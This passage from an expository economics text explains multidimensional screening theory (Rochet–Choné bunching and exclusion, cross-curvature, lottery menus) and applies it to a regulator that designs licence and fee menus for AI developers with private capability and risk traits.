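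Perez Vilcarromero (2022), in *Implementability and Single Crossing in Bidimensional Screening*, finds a similar structure for two traits and one instrument, even when payoffs aren't linear in the traits. Under some conditions on preferences, the allocations compatible with truth-telling are the solutions of a Cauchy problem, in which values along one edge of the trait space determine the values everywhere else. As in the one-trait case, the values along that edge must not decrease.

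Without transfers, *U* must also scale with the type, so that doubling everything a developer cares about doubles its payoff (*Targeting Without Transfers*, 2026). Doubling all these values doesn't change how the developer ranks the options, and without fees nothing else could change its choice. This is why the developer with *c* = 4 and *r* = 1 and the one with *c* = 8 and *r* = 2 both chose scope 2 under a flat fee. A regulator that can't vary the fee can at best learn the ratio of capability to risk, but not the level of either.

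### Which temptations matter

In the one-trait model, each type earns rent because it could imitate the type just below it. The constraints that deter this imitation form a chain, and the regulator knows its order before choosing any allocation. With several traits, the order depends on what the regulator offers.

Take four developers, again described by what they would pay for a unit of scope and a unit of unsupervised running time. The basic developer is (1, 1), the scope specialist (3, 1), the autonomy specialist (1, 3) and the strong developer (3, 3). The basic developer gets the allocation (1, 1) and the strong one gets (4, 4). The regulator is considering two versions of the specialists' options:

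| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope specialist's allocation | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Autonomy specialist's allocation | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Strong developer's payoff from imitating the scope specialist | 6 | 4 |
| Strong developer's payoff from imitating the autonomy specialist | 4 | 6 |
| Strong developer's payoff from imitating the basic developer | 4 | 4 |

With the lowest rents that keep every developer truthful, the basic developer gets no rent, and each specialist gets 2 because it could imitate the basic one. The strong developer gets 6 in both versions because of its greatest temptation, which is to imitate the scope specialist in version 1 and the autonomy specialist in version 2.

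These temptations are the longest routes from the proof of Rochet's theorem. They usually form a tree, with staying out at the root and each type attached to the one it is most tempted to imitate. With one trait and single crossing, the tree has a single branch, which is the same for every implementable allocation. With several traits, changing the allocation can move a type to another branch.

As a result, making an option more generous does not raise rents by a fixed amount. Giving the scope specialist one more unit of running time would raise the strong developer's rent by 2 in version 1, while a small increase would leave that rent unchanged in version 2. The virtual value formula requires knowing in advance who gains from each improvement, so a regulator looking for the best menu has to find the allocation and the tree together.

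Rochet and Stole point out that the difficulty lies in ranking developers consistently across options, rather than in the number of traits. Anyone can number a finite list of developers and treat the number as a single trait, but that numbering needn't rank them the same way for every option.

Having several traits can even reduce the rent that the regulator must leave developers to get truthful reports. If the two specialists were the only possible developers, the regulator could offer (3, 1) and (1, 3) at a fee of 10 each. Each specialist would break even on its own option and lose 4 on the other, so the regulator would learn which was which without leaving any rent.

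### Generalised single crossing

The chain also had a practical advantage: if no type gained from a small lie, no type gained from a large one. In 1988 Preston McAfee and John McMillan proposed a condition that keeps this shortcut with several traits. Let *m(q, t)* be what type *t* would pay for a little more of the allocation at *q*. *Generalised single crossing* requires that, for every *q* and every two types *t* and *t′*, there is some positive number λ for which

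*m(q, t) − m(q, t′) = λ ∇m(q, t′)·(t − t′)*,

where the gradient is taken over the traits. If there are several instruments, the same λ must work for all of them. Roughly, a regulator that knows how willingness to pay changes near one type can extrapolate in a straight line to any other type. It may get the size of the difference wrong, but not its direction.

Rochet and Stole say the condition requires that, under any price schedule, the types who choose the same allocation form a straight line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions. The developer with capability and risk satisfies it, because its willingness to pay, *c* − 2*rq*, is linear in the two traits. Under a flat fee, for example, the developers that choose scope 2 lie on the line *c* = 4*r*.

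Rochet and Choné say that the condition is only slightly more general than requiring payoffs to be linear in the traits, and that the integrability constraints become intractable.

It also covers only menus in which the allocation changes smoothly with the type. Kartik and Kleiner give a counterexample with a single trait between 0 and 1. For one choice of its parameter, types between 0.2 and 0.8 prefer a high option, and types at either end prefer a low one. Suppose a questionnaire gives the low option to anyone who reports 0.2 or less, and the high option to everyone else. A developer at 0.9 prefers the low option. A small lie wouldn't get it, because nearby reports also lead to the high option, but reporting 0.1 would. Generalised single crossing holds and every local check passes, yet the questionnaire isn't incentive compatible. A regulator that sorted developers into a few licence tiers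 would create the same sort of jump in the allocation.

Kartik and Kleiner instead propose *convex choice*, which requires that if two developers strictly prefer the same option to the alternatives, so does every developer whose traits lie on the straight line between theirs. They prove that, apart from some technicalities about indifference, this condition is necessary and sufficient for local checks along straight lines to be enough, with or without jumps. Payoffs that are linear in the traits satisfy the condition.

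Few others do once the options include lotteries, such as a licence that comes with a chance of an audit. Then, under some regularity conditions, either a single combination of the traits determines all preferences or the payoffs can be rewritten in linear form. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, shows that local checks are enough when the possible preferences form a convex set, but can fail when the set is strongly non-convex.

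### Truthful menus without single crossing

Honesty does not require single crossing, because the revelation principle applies to any menu. The cycle condition matters when the regulator starts with a particular allocation rather than a menu.

Single crossing provides a simple test for that allocation. Tian and Hu show that, when types can be ranked, single crossing is exactly the condition under which every increasing allocation can be made truthful, given transfers that can compensate for any change. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (2026) finds a similarly simple test for insurance. Cyclical monotonicity determines whether any premiums would lead each customer to the intended policy, but if risk types are ordered, a simpler condition on how the policies divide losses is sufficient.

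Without single crossing, the regulator can't tell which developers a menu will separate until it works out their choices. The developers with *c* = 4, *r* = 1 and *c* = 8, *r* = 2, for example, choose the same scope under a flat fee. If the fee rises by 2 per unit of scope, the first chooses 1 and the second 1.5. If the regulator instead pays a subsidy of 2 per unit, they choose 3 and 2.5. Truth-telling is optimal for both developers under all three menus, but the flat fee doesn't separate them, and the other two menus put them in opposite orders.

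## What does the best menu look like when two traits are private?

With two private traits, a regulator has to find the best allocation and, at the same time, work out which developers it would tempt to pose as which others. Rochet and Choné do this by choosing the indirect utility *U* first. If *U* is convex, no developer gains by misreporting, and the slopes of *U* give the allocation.

Their model is about a monopolist and its buyers, but the mathematics also fits a regulator that wants to raise as much money as possible from AI developers. As before, *t₁* and *t₂* are what a developer would pay for a unit of deployment scope and a unit of unsupervised running time, but now neither can be negative. The option *q = (q₁, q₂)* costs the regulator *C(q)*, which could include oversight and compensation to third parties. A developer that declines pays nothing and gets nothing.

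The model has as many instruments as traits, unlike the capability and risk example, so a menu can in principle give every type its own option.

### Choosing the rents first

A developer's fee is *t·∇U − U*, so the regulator's average revenue, net of costs, is

*∫ [t·∇U(t) − U(t) − C(∇U(t))] f(t) dt*,

where *f* is the density of types. The regulator looks for the convex, nowhere negative *U* that makes this as large as possible. Rochet and Choné prove that there is exactly one, given some conditions on *C* and *f*.

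Convexity is the awkward constraint, so they first drop it, which gives what they call the relaxed problem. Suppose the regulator raises each type's payoff by a small amount *h(t)*. To a first approximation, net revenue changes by

*∫ [v·∇h − hf] dt*, where *v(t) = [t − ∇C(q(t))] f(t)*.

The vector *v* measures distortion. Each component is the gap between what the developer would pay for a little more of an instrument and what that would cost, multiplied by the density. If the allocation is efficient, *v* is zero. Integration by parts turns the change in revenue into

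*∫ h v·n dσ − ∫ h (div v + f) dt*.

The first integral runs along the edge of the set of types, where *n* points straight outwards. The divergence, *div v*, is *∂v₁/∂t₁ + ∂v₂/∂t₂*. Where developers earn a positive rent, the regulator could move *U* up or down, so at the optimum neither move can help. This requires

*div v = −f* inside the set and *v·n = 0* at the edge.

With one trait, these conditions become *v′ = −f* and *v* = 0 at the highest type. So *v = 1 − F*, which is Mussa and Rosen's formula. With two traits there is one equation for two components of *v*, and the regulator can no longer work out the distortion one type at a time. It has to solve a partial differential equation for *U*.

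The edge condition extends the rule that the highest type gets the efficient quality. If costs are quadratic, a developer with the highest possible value for scope gets the efficient amount of scope, but may get too little running time.

### Why some developers get nothing

Suppose the two traits are independent and uniform between 1 and 2, and *C(q) = |q|²/2*, half the sum of the squared amounts. The regulator could simply use Mussa and Rosen's menu twice, once for each instrument. Developers with different traits would then choose different options, each would keep a rent of *(t₁ − 1)² + (t₂ − 1)²*, and the regulator would earn 4/3 on average.

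Now add an entry charge of 0.01 to every purchase. Developers whose rent was below 0.01 leave, and the others keep their old choices.

| | One trait | Two traits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers that leave | 10% | 0.8% |
| Gain from those that stay | 0.0090 | 0.0099 |
| Net revenue lost from those that leave | 0.0097 | 0.0013 |

The charge loses money when only one trait is private, but it is clearly worthwhile when two are, because only developers close to the lowest type in both traits leave, and there are few of them.

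Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that this result extends beyond the example. Suppose there are *m* traits and the regulator raises every fee by a small amount *ε*. It gains about *ε* per developer. If the lowest type is at a corner and was buying some of each instrument, the developers that leave are those within a distance of order *ε* of it in every trait. Their share, and the revenue lost, are of order *εᵐ*. With two or more traits, the loss is smaller than the gain once *ε* is small enough, so a menu that serves everyone can't be the best. With one trait, both are of order *ε*, and either can be larger.

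In the entry-charge example, the loss is of order *ε* to the power 3/2, because the lowest type buys almost nothing and rents rise slowly from there. The loss is still smaller than the gain.

Armstrong's theorem assumes that the set of types is strictly convex, which rules out flat edges. Along a flat edge, a menu could leave a whole row of developers with no rent, and raising the fee by *ε* would then lose a strip of developers of width *ε*. McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, study flat edges when types are uniform and costs are quadratic. In that case, either the regulator excludes a positive share of developers, or the developers without rent occupy a stretch of the edge. They find that the regulator excludes developers around the lowest corner in the squares they study.

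In the one-trait example in McCann (2025), *Valuing multiple dimensions of heterogeneity*, the trait is uniform between *a* and *a* + 1. The seller turns some buyers away when *a* is below 1 and serves everyone otherwise, except the very lowest type when *a* = 1. With two traits, the seller still excludes some buyers however large *a* is.

### Why others share an option

The relaxed solution would also solve the full problem if it were convex, but it rarely is. Rochet and Choné computed it for types spread evenly over the square from 2 to 3. The region without rent runs along the left and bottom edges and reaches the corners (2, 3) and (3, 2), while a developer halfway between those corners earns a rent. No menu can produce this pattern, because the halfway developer's payoff from any option is the average of the two corner developers' payoffs. Any option that gives the halfway developer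 a rent must therefore give one to at least one of the corner developers.

The regulator wants to take all the surplus from developers along the lower edges while still serving the ones in between. It can't do both, so it compromises by giving a whole row of developers the same option.

McCann and colleagues' work suggests another way to see the conflict. On the square from *a* to *a* + 1, the edge condition would give scope *a* to a developer on the left edge that had an option to itself. An excluded developer just below it on the same edge would get 0. If the allocation can't jump, there must be a stretch of bunched developers between them. When *a* is 0, the two amounts are equal, and the only bunching is exclusion.

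This explains why earlier economists had found solutions without bunching. In Robert Wilson's 1993 example, types are spread evenly over a quarter-disc of radius 1, whose corner represents a developer that values neither instrument. The best menu excludes the third of developers closest to the corner and separates all the others. Rochet and Choné show that if the whole quarter-disc is moved even slightly away from zero, the best menu involves bunching again.

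Bunching can also occur when the second trait barely varies. In another example, types fill an ellipse, with the first trait running from *a* − 1 to *a* + 1 and the second varying by at most *b* around zero. Once *a* exceeds about 3.77, bunching occurs for every positive *b*, although there is none when *b* is zero. A regulator that is almost certain about one trait therefore can't assume that the one-trait theory is even approximately right about which types will be separated.

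It doesn't help if the traits are unrelated, either. Rochet and Choné also study two independent traits with exponential distributions. In their solution, small buyers take equal amounts of both goods, even though selling each good on its own menu looks natural in this case. They draw the border between these buyers and the separated ones as a straight line, which later turned out to be wrong for the square.

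### Sweeping

To find the best menu with convexity included, Rochet and Choné track the regulator's marginal loss, the amount it would lose per unit of extra rent given to each type. From the formula above, this loss is *div v + f* inside the set of types and *−v·n* along its edge. In the relaxed problem, it is zero wherever developers earn rent. In the full problem, it is still zero for separated developers, but not for each member of a bunch.

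Developers in a bunch share an allocation, so *U* is straight along the bunch. The regulator can bend *U* upwards at the ends but not in the middle, because *U* would then no longer be convex. The marginal loss can therefore be negative in the middle, where the regulator would like to leave developers more, as long as it is positive at the ends.

The exact condition uses *sweeping*, an operation from potential theory that spreads the mass at each point of a distribution around that point without moving its centre of gravity. At the optimum, sweeping the negative part of the loss within each bunch must produce the positive part. *On the Hausdorff dimension and singularities of the monopolist's free boundary curve* (2026) describes this as a convex ordering of the two parts. Spreading mass in this way never lowers the average of a convex function, so no change that keeps *U* convex can raise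 revenue.

Sweeping preserves total mass, so the regulator gains nothing from a small change in the fee for the shared option. The regulator also gains nothing from a small change in the option itself, because sweeping preserves average position. Rochet and Choné prove that with one trait, the sweeping conditions are the same as Mussa and Rosen's ironing conditions.

Researchers can use sweeping to test a proposed solution, but not to find one. In practice, they guess the shape of the bunches, often from a computer simulation, and then check whether their guess meets the conditions.

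### The square from 1 to 2

When the two traits are again uniform between 1 and 2 and *C(q) = |q|²/2*, the efficient allocation is *q = t*. Rochet and Choné's best menu for this square excludes types at the lower left, bunches types in a strip, and separates types at the upper right.

The size of the excluded region comes from a simple balance. Giving every developer one more dollar of rent costs the regulator one dollar per developer, so the marginal loss must add up to 1 over the whole square. Bunches contribute nothing in total, and neither do separated types, so the excluded region accounts for all of it. There *q* is zero and *v = t*, which makes the marginal loss 3 per unit of area and 1 per unit of length along the left and bottom edges:

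*3 × area + length = 1*.

Rochet and Choné take the region to be a triangle below a line on which *t₁ + t₂* is constant. If its two equal sides have length *ℓ*, then 3*ℓ*²/2 + 2*ℓ* = 1, so *ℓ* is about 0.387 and the line is *t₁ + t₂* = 2.387.

In the strip above this line, every developer with the same sum gets the same option, with equal amounts *g* of scope and running time. Let *s = t₁ + t₂ − 2*. The marginal losses in each bunch must cancel, so

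*(3 − 2g′)s + 2(1 − g) = 0*,

where the first term comes from the developers between the ends and the second from the two ends. Starting from *g* = 0 at the exclusion line, the solution is

*g(s) = 1 + 3s/4 − 1/(2s)*.

For example, developers at (1, 1.5), (1.25, 1.25) and (1.5, 1) all have traits that sum to 2.5. Each gets 0.375 of each instrument for a fee of about 0.915. The marginal loss is 0.625 at each end of this bunch and totals −1.25 between the ends, so sweeping the middle out to the ends gives the required balance.

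Rochet and Choné end the strip where *g* reaches 1, at *t₁ + t₂* = 2.816. Above that, the condition *div v = −f* becomes

*∂q₁/∂t₁ + ∂q₂/∂t₂ = 3*,

which has no simple solution here. By the 1998 formulas, then, the regulator treats developers as follows:

| Treatment | Value of *t₁ + t₂* | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | below 2.387 | 7.5% |
| Bunched by the sum | 2.387 to 2.816 | 25.8% |
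| Separated | above 2.816 | 66.7% |

### Correcting the square

Simulations by Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg (2010) and by Jean-Marie Mirebeau (2016) suggested that the second border isn't straight. McCann and Zhang proved in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"* (2023) that a straight border contradicts Rochet and Choné's own claim that the allocation varies continuously up to the edge.

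On this square, the straight border would meet the left edge at (1, 1.816), where a developer gets one unit of each instrument. At the top of that edge, (1, 2), the edge condition gives a developer two units of running time. Running time would therefore have to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.184, a rate of more than 5. But the two rates of increase in the separated region add up to 3, and convexity prevents either from being negative, so neither can exceed 3.

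Rochet and Choné had overlooked a group of developers between the strip and the separated region. They are also bunched, but each bunch runs from the left or bottom edge to a point inside the square, and the bunches gradually change direction. McCann and Zhang adopt the terms *blunt bunching* for bunches that depend only on the sum and *targeted bunching* for the new kind, which still sorts developers by their stronger trait.

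In a companion paper, *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023), McCann and Zhang give the equations that the corrected solution should satisfy. They prove that any convex solution with sufficiently regular borders is the best menu. They also rederive the 1998 exclusion line, assuming that a band of bunched types lies between the excluded types and the separated ones. The second border, between the bunched and separated types, has no formula and must be found as part of the solution.

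It is not yet known whether the assumption holds for the square from 1 to 2. In an October 2026 revision, McCann and colleagues prove that blunt bunching occurs when the lowest value of each trait is at least 11/2 − √2, or about 4.1, and that it disappears when that value is close enough to zero. In a 2025 talk, McCann had put the first threshold at about 2.1. A lowest value of 1 is below both figures, so neither guarantees blunt bunching there, but nobody has shown that 1 is close enough to zero to rule it out. Targeted bunching occurs for every positive lowest value.

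If the square has blunt bunching, the excluded region is a triangle, and both the line at 2.387 and the 7.5% share still hold. If it doesn't, the region probably has a curved border, but the balance condition still limits its size. The region is convex, and it includes every developer that values both instruments less than some excluded developer does. So if it covers a length *ℓ* of each lower edge, it contains the right triangle with legs *ℓ* and fits inside the square with sides *ℓ*. The balance condition then puts *ℓ* between 0.333 and 0.387, and the excluded share between 7.5% and 11.1%.

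The other two shares are wrong in both cases because they depend on the straight border at 2.816. A regulator would have to compute the correct ones numerically.

The corrected description also depends on the allocation varying smoothly up to the edges of the square. *Global regularity and free boundary geometry in the planar Choné-Rochet model* (Chen, Figalli and Zhang, 2026) points out that the older proofs of continuity up to the edge were incomplete and offers a new one. McCann and colleagues report in their revision that the new proof used one of their own estimates, which turned out to be wrong, and that the stronger form of smoothness fails for some triangles. They still expect it to hold for squares. If it does, Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that the border between targeted bunching and separation is a smooth curve.

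### What each choice reveals

All of the choices on the square are truthful, but how much they reveal varies widely.

A developer that stays out reveals only that it belongs to the excluded region, so an observer can't tell whether it is at (1, 1) or (1.3, 1).

A developer in a blunt bunch reveals the sum of its traits. Someone who sees the developer buy 0.375 of each instrument can conclude that the sum is 2.5, but the developer's value for scope could be anything from 1 to 1.5. In a targeted bunch, the developer reveals a different weighted sum, with weights that depend on the option it picked.

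A separated developer reveals both traits, which the observer reads from the slopes of the fee schedule, *t = ∇p(q)*, as in the one-trait model. Shared options are at corners of the schedule, as they were under ironing.

An observer who knows the menu can tell these cases apart. McCann and colleagues show that, with uniform types and quadratic costs, every option that more than one type chooses lies on the boundary of the set of options sold, so any option in the interior has exactly one type of buyer. The regulator would therefore know which of its inferences were precise.

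The menu would reveal least about developers who place a low value on both scope and running time. Rochet and Choné think that this pattern is common, and point out that makers of cars and computers also seem to offer less variety at the cheap end. It could be a serious drawback for AI. If liability makes a risky model less profitable to deploy widely, many developers with risky models will be in this group.

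### Charging the social cost

This loss of information comes from the regulator's wish to capture rent. Suppose it gives developers' profit Baron and Myerson's weight *α*, so that an extra dollar of rent costs it only 1 − *α*. On the square, the balance condition for the excluded region becomes

*(3 − α) × area + length = 1 − α*.

The same geometric argument as before gives these limits:

| Weight on developers' profit (*α*) | Share of developers excluded |
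|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% to 11.1% |
| ½ | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 1 | none |

Armstrong's argument still applies whenever *α* is below 1, because the regulator then gains (1 − *α*)*ε* from a small fee rise and loses much less. But exclusion shrinks to nothing as *α* approaches 1. At *α* = 1 the regulator no longer cares who keeps the surplus, so the conflict that caused the bunching is gone.

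Such a regulator can set *p(q) = C(q)*, charging for each option what it costs everyone else. McCann and Zhang compare their monopolist with a co-operative that sells to its members on these terms. A developer then maximises *t·q − C(q)*, which is the total surplus, so it picks the efficient option. On the square it pays *|t|²/2* and chooses *q = t*, so an observer can read both traits from its choice.

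More generally, a developer that buys some of each instrument chooses *q* so that *t = ∇C(q)*. If *C* is smooth, no two such developers with different traits choose the same option. Bunching can still occur if the cost schedule has a corner, or if the first unit of an instrument costs more than some developers would pay for it, but that bunching would be efficient and unrelated to rent.

As in Loeb and Magat's scheme, the regulator needs to know only the social cost of each option, not how common each type is. Unlike theirs, this menu needs no subsidies, since the fees exactly cover the costs. Developers keep all the surplus, which averages 7/3 on the square.

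The regulator can take back some of this without losing any information. The lowest type earns 1, so a flat charge of 1 on every purchase drives nobody away and changes nobody's choice. The two one-trait menus raise more, 4/3 on average, and also separate every developer. Adding an entry charge of about 0.18 to these menus raises the average to roughly 1.40, but it excludes about 14% of developers and so loses information about them.

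Charging the social cost works only if harm depends on the option chosen and not on who chooses it. If the same release does more harm with one developer's model than with another's, no single fee for that option can equal the social cost of both.

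## When does the design problem stop being convex?

The regulator's problem is convex in Rochet and Choné's model. Bunching arises on the square because the relaxed solution isn't convex, which is a separate property from the convexity of the problem.

A maximisation problem is a *convex program* if the average of any two feasible choices is also feasible and earns at least the average of what the two earn. In such a problem, a small step towards the best menu raises revenue whenever the current menu isn't already the best, so a regulator that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a menu that is only locally best.

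Rochet and Choné's problem has both properties. With quadratic costs, maximising revenue is the same as minimising

*∫ [½|∇U(t) − t|² + U(t)] f(t) dt*

over all convex, nowhere negative *U*, which is the form that O'Brien (2026), in *Monopolist nonlinear pricing in a seller's market*, uses. The first term is the surplus lost because the allocation differs from the efficient one, and the second is the rent. The average of two convex functions is convex, and averaging two allocations never makes the squared term larger than its average. So there is a single best menu, even though it excludes some developers and bunches others.

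O'Brien also proves that the excluded share shrinks towards zero as every type's values rise by the same amount. On the square from 10 to 11, the share is about 0.12% by the balance condition used earlier, compared with at least 7.5% on the square from 1 to 2.

The problem itself stops being convex when two workable menus have no workable average. (Singh and colleagues' licences rely on another convexity condition, which concerns the evidence that rule-breaking providers could produce and is unrelated to either claim.)

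### Two menus without an average

The simplest cause is a gap in what the regulator can offer. Pass (2018), in *Convexity and multi-dimensional screening for spaces with different dimensions*, gives an example with one trait. Suppose a regulator can offer only one licence, which costs it 1 to oversee. Developers value the licence at between 1 and 2, with most values near 1 and a smaller cluster near 2. After rescaling Pass's numbers so that the shares of developers add up to 1, the results are:

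| Fee | Developers licensed | Net revenue per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 33% | 0.1125 |
| 1.50 | 22% | 0.1111 |
| 1.66 | 17% | 0.1125 |

The low and high fees are equally good, and the fee halfway between them is worse. If slightly more developers had values just above 1.66, the high fee would be best, and nearly half of the developers licensed at the low fee would lose their licences if the regulator switched to it. A small change in the regulator's beliefs can therefore change the best menu a lot.

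Averaging the rents from the two good menus would give half a licence to developers with values between 1.34 and 1.66, but no such licence exists. If the regulator could offer a half licence for 0.67, at an oversight cost of ¼, and charge 1.50 for the full licence, it would earn 0.152 per developer, 35% more than before. A regulator that sorts developers into a few fixed tiers likewise can't offer anything between them.

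### Cross-curvature

Figalli, Kim and McCann (2010), in *When is multidimensional screening a convex program?*, analyze the case where there are no gaps but payoffs need not be linear in the traits. They assume equal numbers of traits and instruments. Option *y* is worth *b(t, y)* to type *t*, so if *t* chooses *y*, the slope of its indirect utility is *∇U(t) = ∇ₜb(t, y)*.

Their *twist condition* is a version of single crossing for several traits. It requires that any two different options give a type different slopes, and that the same holds with types and options swapped. They also assume that the slopes available to each type form a convex set, again in both directions. Then, for any two options and any type *t*, exactly one option has a slope for *t* halfway between theirs.

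Now take two truthful menus that give type *t* the options *y₀* and *y₁*, and average their rents. Type *t* must now get the halfway option, *y½*. Let

*g(y) = b(t′, y) − b(t, y)*

be the imitation gain, meaning how much more *y* is worth to another type *t′* than to *t*. Because the original menus were truthful, the average rents, *Ū*, satisfy

*Ū(t′) − Ū(t) ≥ ½g(y₀) + ½g(y₁)*.

To stop *t′* from imitating *t* under the averaged menu, the left-hand side has to be at least *g(y½)*. It always is if

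*g(y½) ≤ ½g(y₀) + ½g(y₁)*,

or, in words, if the halfway option is no more tempting to an impostor than the two original options are on average.

Requiring this for all types and options is equivalent to *non-negative cross-curvature*. The formal definition takes a path of types *t(s)* and a path of options *y(u)* and requires that

*∂⁴b(t(s), y(u)) / ∂s²∂u² ≥ 0* at *s = u = 0*,

whenever at least one of the paths is straight when measured by slopes. That means either that *∇ᵧb(t(s), y(0))* changes at a constant rate along the path of types, or that *∇ₜb(t(0), y(u))* does so along the path of options.

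Figalli and colleagues prove that, given their other assumptions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the feasible indirect utilities to form a convex set. Averaging two feasible indirect utilities must also yield at least the average of their revenues. This holds if every option would be a best choice for some type when the regulator charged exactly what each option cost. The problem is then a convex program. Under slightly stronger conditions, the outcome is also unique and stable, so small changes in payoffs, costs or the distribution of types have only small effects on what nearly every developer chooses.

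The linear payoff *t·q* only just meets the condition for convexity. Its cross-curvature is exactly zero, so a small departure from linearity can either preserve convexity or destroy it. Suppose we add an interaction between traits and instruments, making the payoff *t·q + A(t)B(q)*. The problem stays convex if *A* and *B* are both convex and not too steep, and the sets of types and options are suitably rounded. It stops being convex if *A* is strongly convex and *B* is concave. This would happen if the extra value of a better model grew ever faster with its traits but levelled off as deployment widened. Nobody has measured such a term for AI, so a regulator can't assume that it has the sign needed for convexity.

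In a geographic example from Figalli and colleagues, a monopolist sells a service at different locations, and each customer's loss grows with the square of the distance to the chosen location. On flat ground, the problem is equivalent to Rochet and Choné's. It is still convex for a town at the bottom of a valley, but not for a town on a mountain pass. Figalli and colleagues conjecture that bunching persists under small changes to linear payoffs that keep cross-curvature non-negative, but not, in general, under changes that make it negative.

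If the condition fails, the regulator loses the guarantee of a single, stable solution. A particular problem may still happen to have one.

### More traits than instruments

The developer with capability *c* and risk *r* falls outside this theory because it has two traits and the regulator has only one instrument. At scope *q*, its indirect utility has slope *q* in *c* and −*q²* in *r*. Suppose a developer gets scope 1 under one menu and scope 3 under another. The slopes are (1, −1) and (3, −9), which average to (2, −5). A first slope of 2 requires scope 2, but scope 2 has slopes (2, −4). No menu therefore produces the average of the two indirect utilities, so the problem isn't convex.

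Pass shows that the problem is typically not convex when there are more traits than instruments. Convexity then requires that the extra traits carry no independent economic information, so the types must fall into groups whose members choose alike under every possible fee schedule. That would be true if the developer's payoff before fees were (*c* − *r*)*q*, since only the difference between the traits would matter. It isn't true in the capability and risk model, because a new fee schedule can separate developers that chose the same scope under the old one.

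The regulator could fill the gap by letting scope vary. A licence that allows scope 1 in one month and scope 3 in the next has an average *q* of 2 and an average *q²* of 5, which are the missing slopes. A coin toss between the two scopes would give the same expected payoffs. Variability gives the regulator a second instrument because developers with a high *r* dislike it more.

Some non-convex problems are fairly easy to solve. Abdul Halim and Pass (2025), in *Multi-to one-dimensional screening and semi-discrete optimal transport*, study the case of two traits and one instrument, with payoffs linear in the traits, as in the capability and risk model. They give conditions under which the solution is *nested*. With a finite list of options, this means a developer may be indifferent between two neighbouring options but never among three or more. When the solution is nested, the regulator can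 find the best menu with a formula or a simple computation.

Having fewer instruments than traits may also reduce exclusion. Figalli and colleagues report a result by Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov that, with two traits and one instrument, exclusion usually does not occur.

### Attractive outside options

Outside options can create a gap too. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to every developer and costs the regulator nothing. Half of the developers could earn 2 elsewhere, and the other half could earn 6. A fee of 4 attracts everyone, while a fee of 8 attracts only the first half, so both raise an average of 4 across all developers. A fee of 6 raises an average of only 3 because it also attracts only the first half.

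The design problem stops being convex when the regulator can leave some developers out, because each developer either signs up or does not. If the regulator insisted on signing up every developer, this difficulty would not arise, since each menu would have to leave every developer at least 6, and any average of two such menus would too. Figalli and colleagues keep their problem convex by treating the outside option as one of the products, which the seller must offer at cost.

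Even when the design problem stays convex, outside options can make the best menu depend more on the distribution of types. When one trait is private and every type's outside option is worth nothing, cutoff rules are best for any distribution. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) proves that cutoff rules remain best with richer outside options if the distribution is regular, but gives a counterexample for other distributions.

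### Strange menus

The best menu can look strange even when the problem is convex. In *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*, Hart and Reny (2015) consider a seller with several goods and no costs, facing a buyer whose values for the goods add up. If the seller can offer lotteries, the problem is convex, and with finitely many buyer types it is a linear program. For a regulator, the goods could be permission to release a model publicly and permission to run it unsupervised.

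Suppose three equally common developers value the two permissions at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The regulator could sell the second permission for 2 and the pair for 5, which raises 7. If it also sold the first permission for 1, the third developer could buy only that and keep a surplus of 2. The regulator would then have to cut the price of the pair to 4, and would still raise 7.

It does better by selling a 50% chance of the first permission for 0.50. The third developer would keep only 1 from this option, no more than it already keeps, so the price of both permissions can stay at 5 and the total rises to 7.5. With a single permission, a lottery can never raise revenue in this way.

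Some distributions require a menu with infinitely many options. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) notes that this can happen with two goods and simple distributions. *Searchable Menus* (Yang and Dworczak, 2026) cites a more extreme result by Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan: for any limit on the number of options, there are distributions for which every menu within that limit earns a tiny fraction of the maximum.

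Revenue can also fall when developers' values rise. In another of Hart and Reny's examples, the best menu offers the first good for 1, the second for 2 and both for 4. A buyer who values the first good at 1 and the second at 2 buys the second. If this buyer's value for the first good rises to 2, the buyer switches to it and pays 1 instead of 2. When a twelfth of all buyers change in this way, the maximum revenue falls from 2.75 to about 2.67, and the seller can't reduce the loss by changing its prices. A drop in a regulator's fee income therefore wouldn't prove that models had become less valuable.

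An increase in buyers' values can't lower the seller's maximum revenue if there is only one good, if all buyers' values rise by the same amount, or if the original best menu uses no lotteries and prices bundles only by the number of goods. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) proves that requiring buyers with higher values never to pay less can greatly reduce revenue. For some distributions of values, the maximum revenue is infinite, but menus that meet this requirement earn only a bounded amount.

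In *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Lahr and Niemeyer (2024) explain why researchers have found so few general rules about the best menu. With one good, only menus with a single posted price can be uniquely optimal. With two or more goods, any menu that buyers are free to decline has another menu arbitrarily close to it that is uniquely optimal for some distribution of types. "Close" means that nearly all types get nearly the same allocation. A regulator that doesn't know the distribution can therefore rule out almost nothing on theoretical grounds.

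The same difficulty affects *proper scoring rules*, which reward a forecaster for reporting probabilities honestly. If there are two possible outcomes, a regulator can search for the best rule among those with at most three options. With three or more outcomes, such as no incident, a minor incident or a major incident, Lahr and Niemeyer expect that the best rules have no explicit general description.

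Their results assume that payoffs are linear and that the marginal cost of providing a good doesn't rise, so they don't cover Rochet and Choné's square, where costs are quadratic. Even there, the best menu depends on the distribution.

### Computing a menu

Without formulas, a regulator would have to use a computer. *A General Solution to the Quasi Linear Screening Problem* (Carlier, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) provides an algorithm for any finite list of types. It tracks an allocation for each type and a weight for each possible imitation. The weight on type *i* imitating type *j* measures how much that temptation adds to the rents the regulator must pay.

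Each round has three steps. First, the algorithm adjusts the allocations to increase surplus minus the weighted imitation gains, with a penalty for large moves. Second, it extrapolates by applying the same change again. Third, it changes each weight in proportion to the imitation gain at the extrapolated allocation, then moves to the nearest set of weights consistent with how common each type is. The algorithm determines which types to pool and which imitations matter as it runs.

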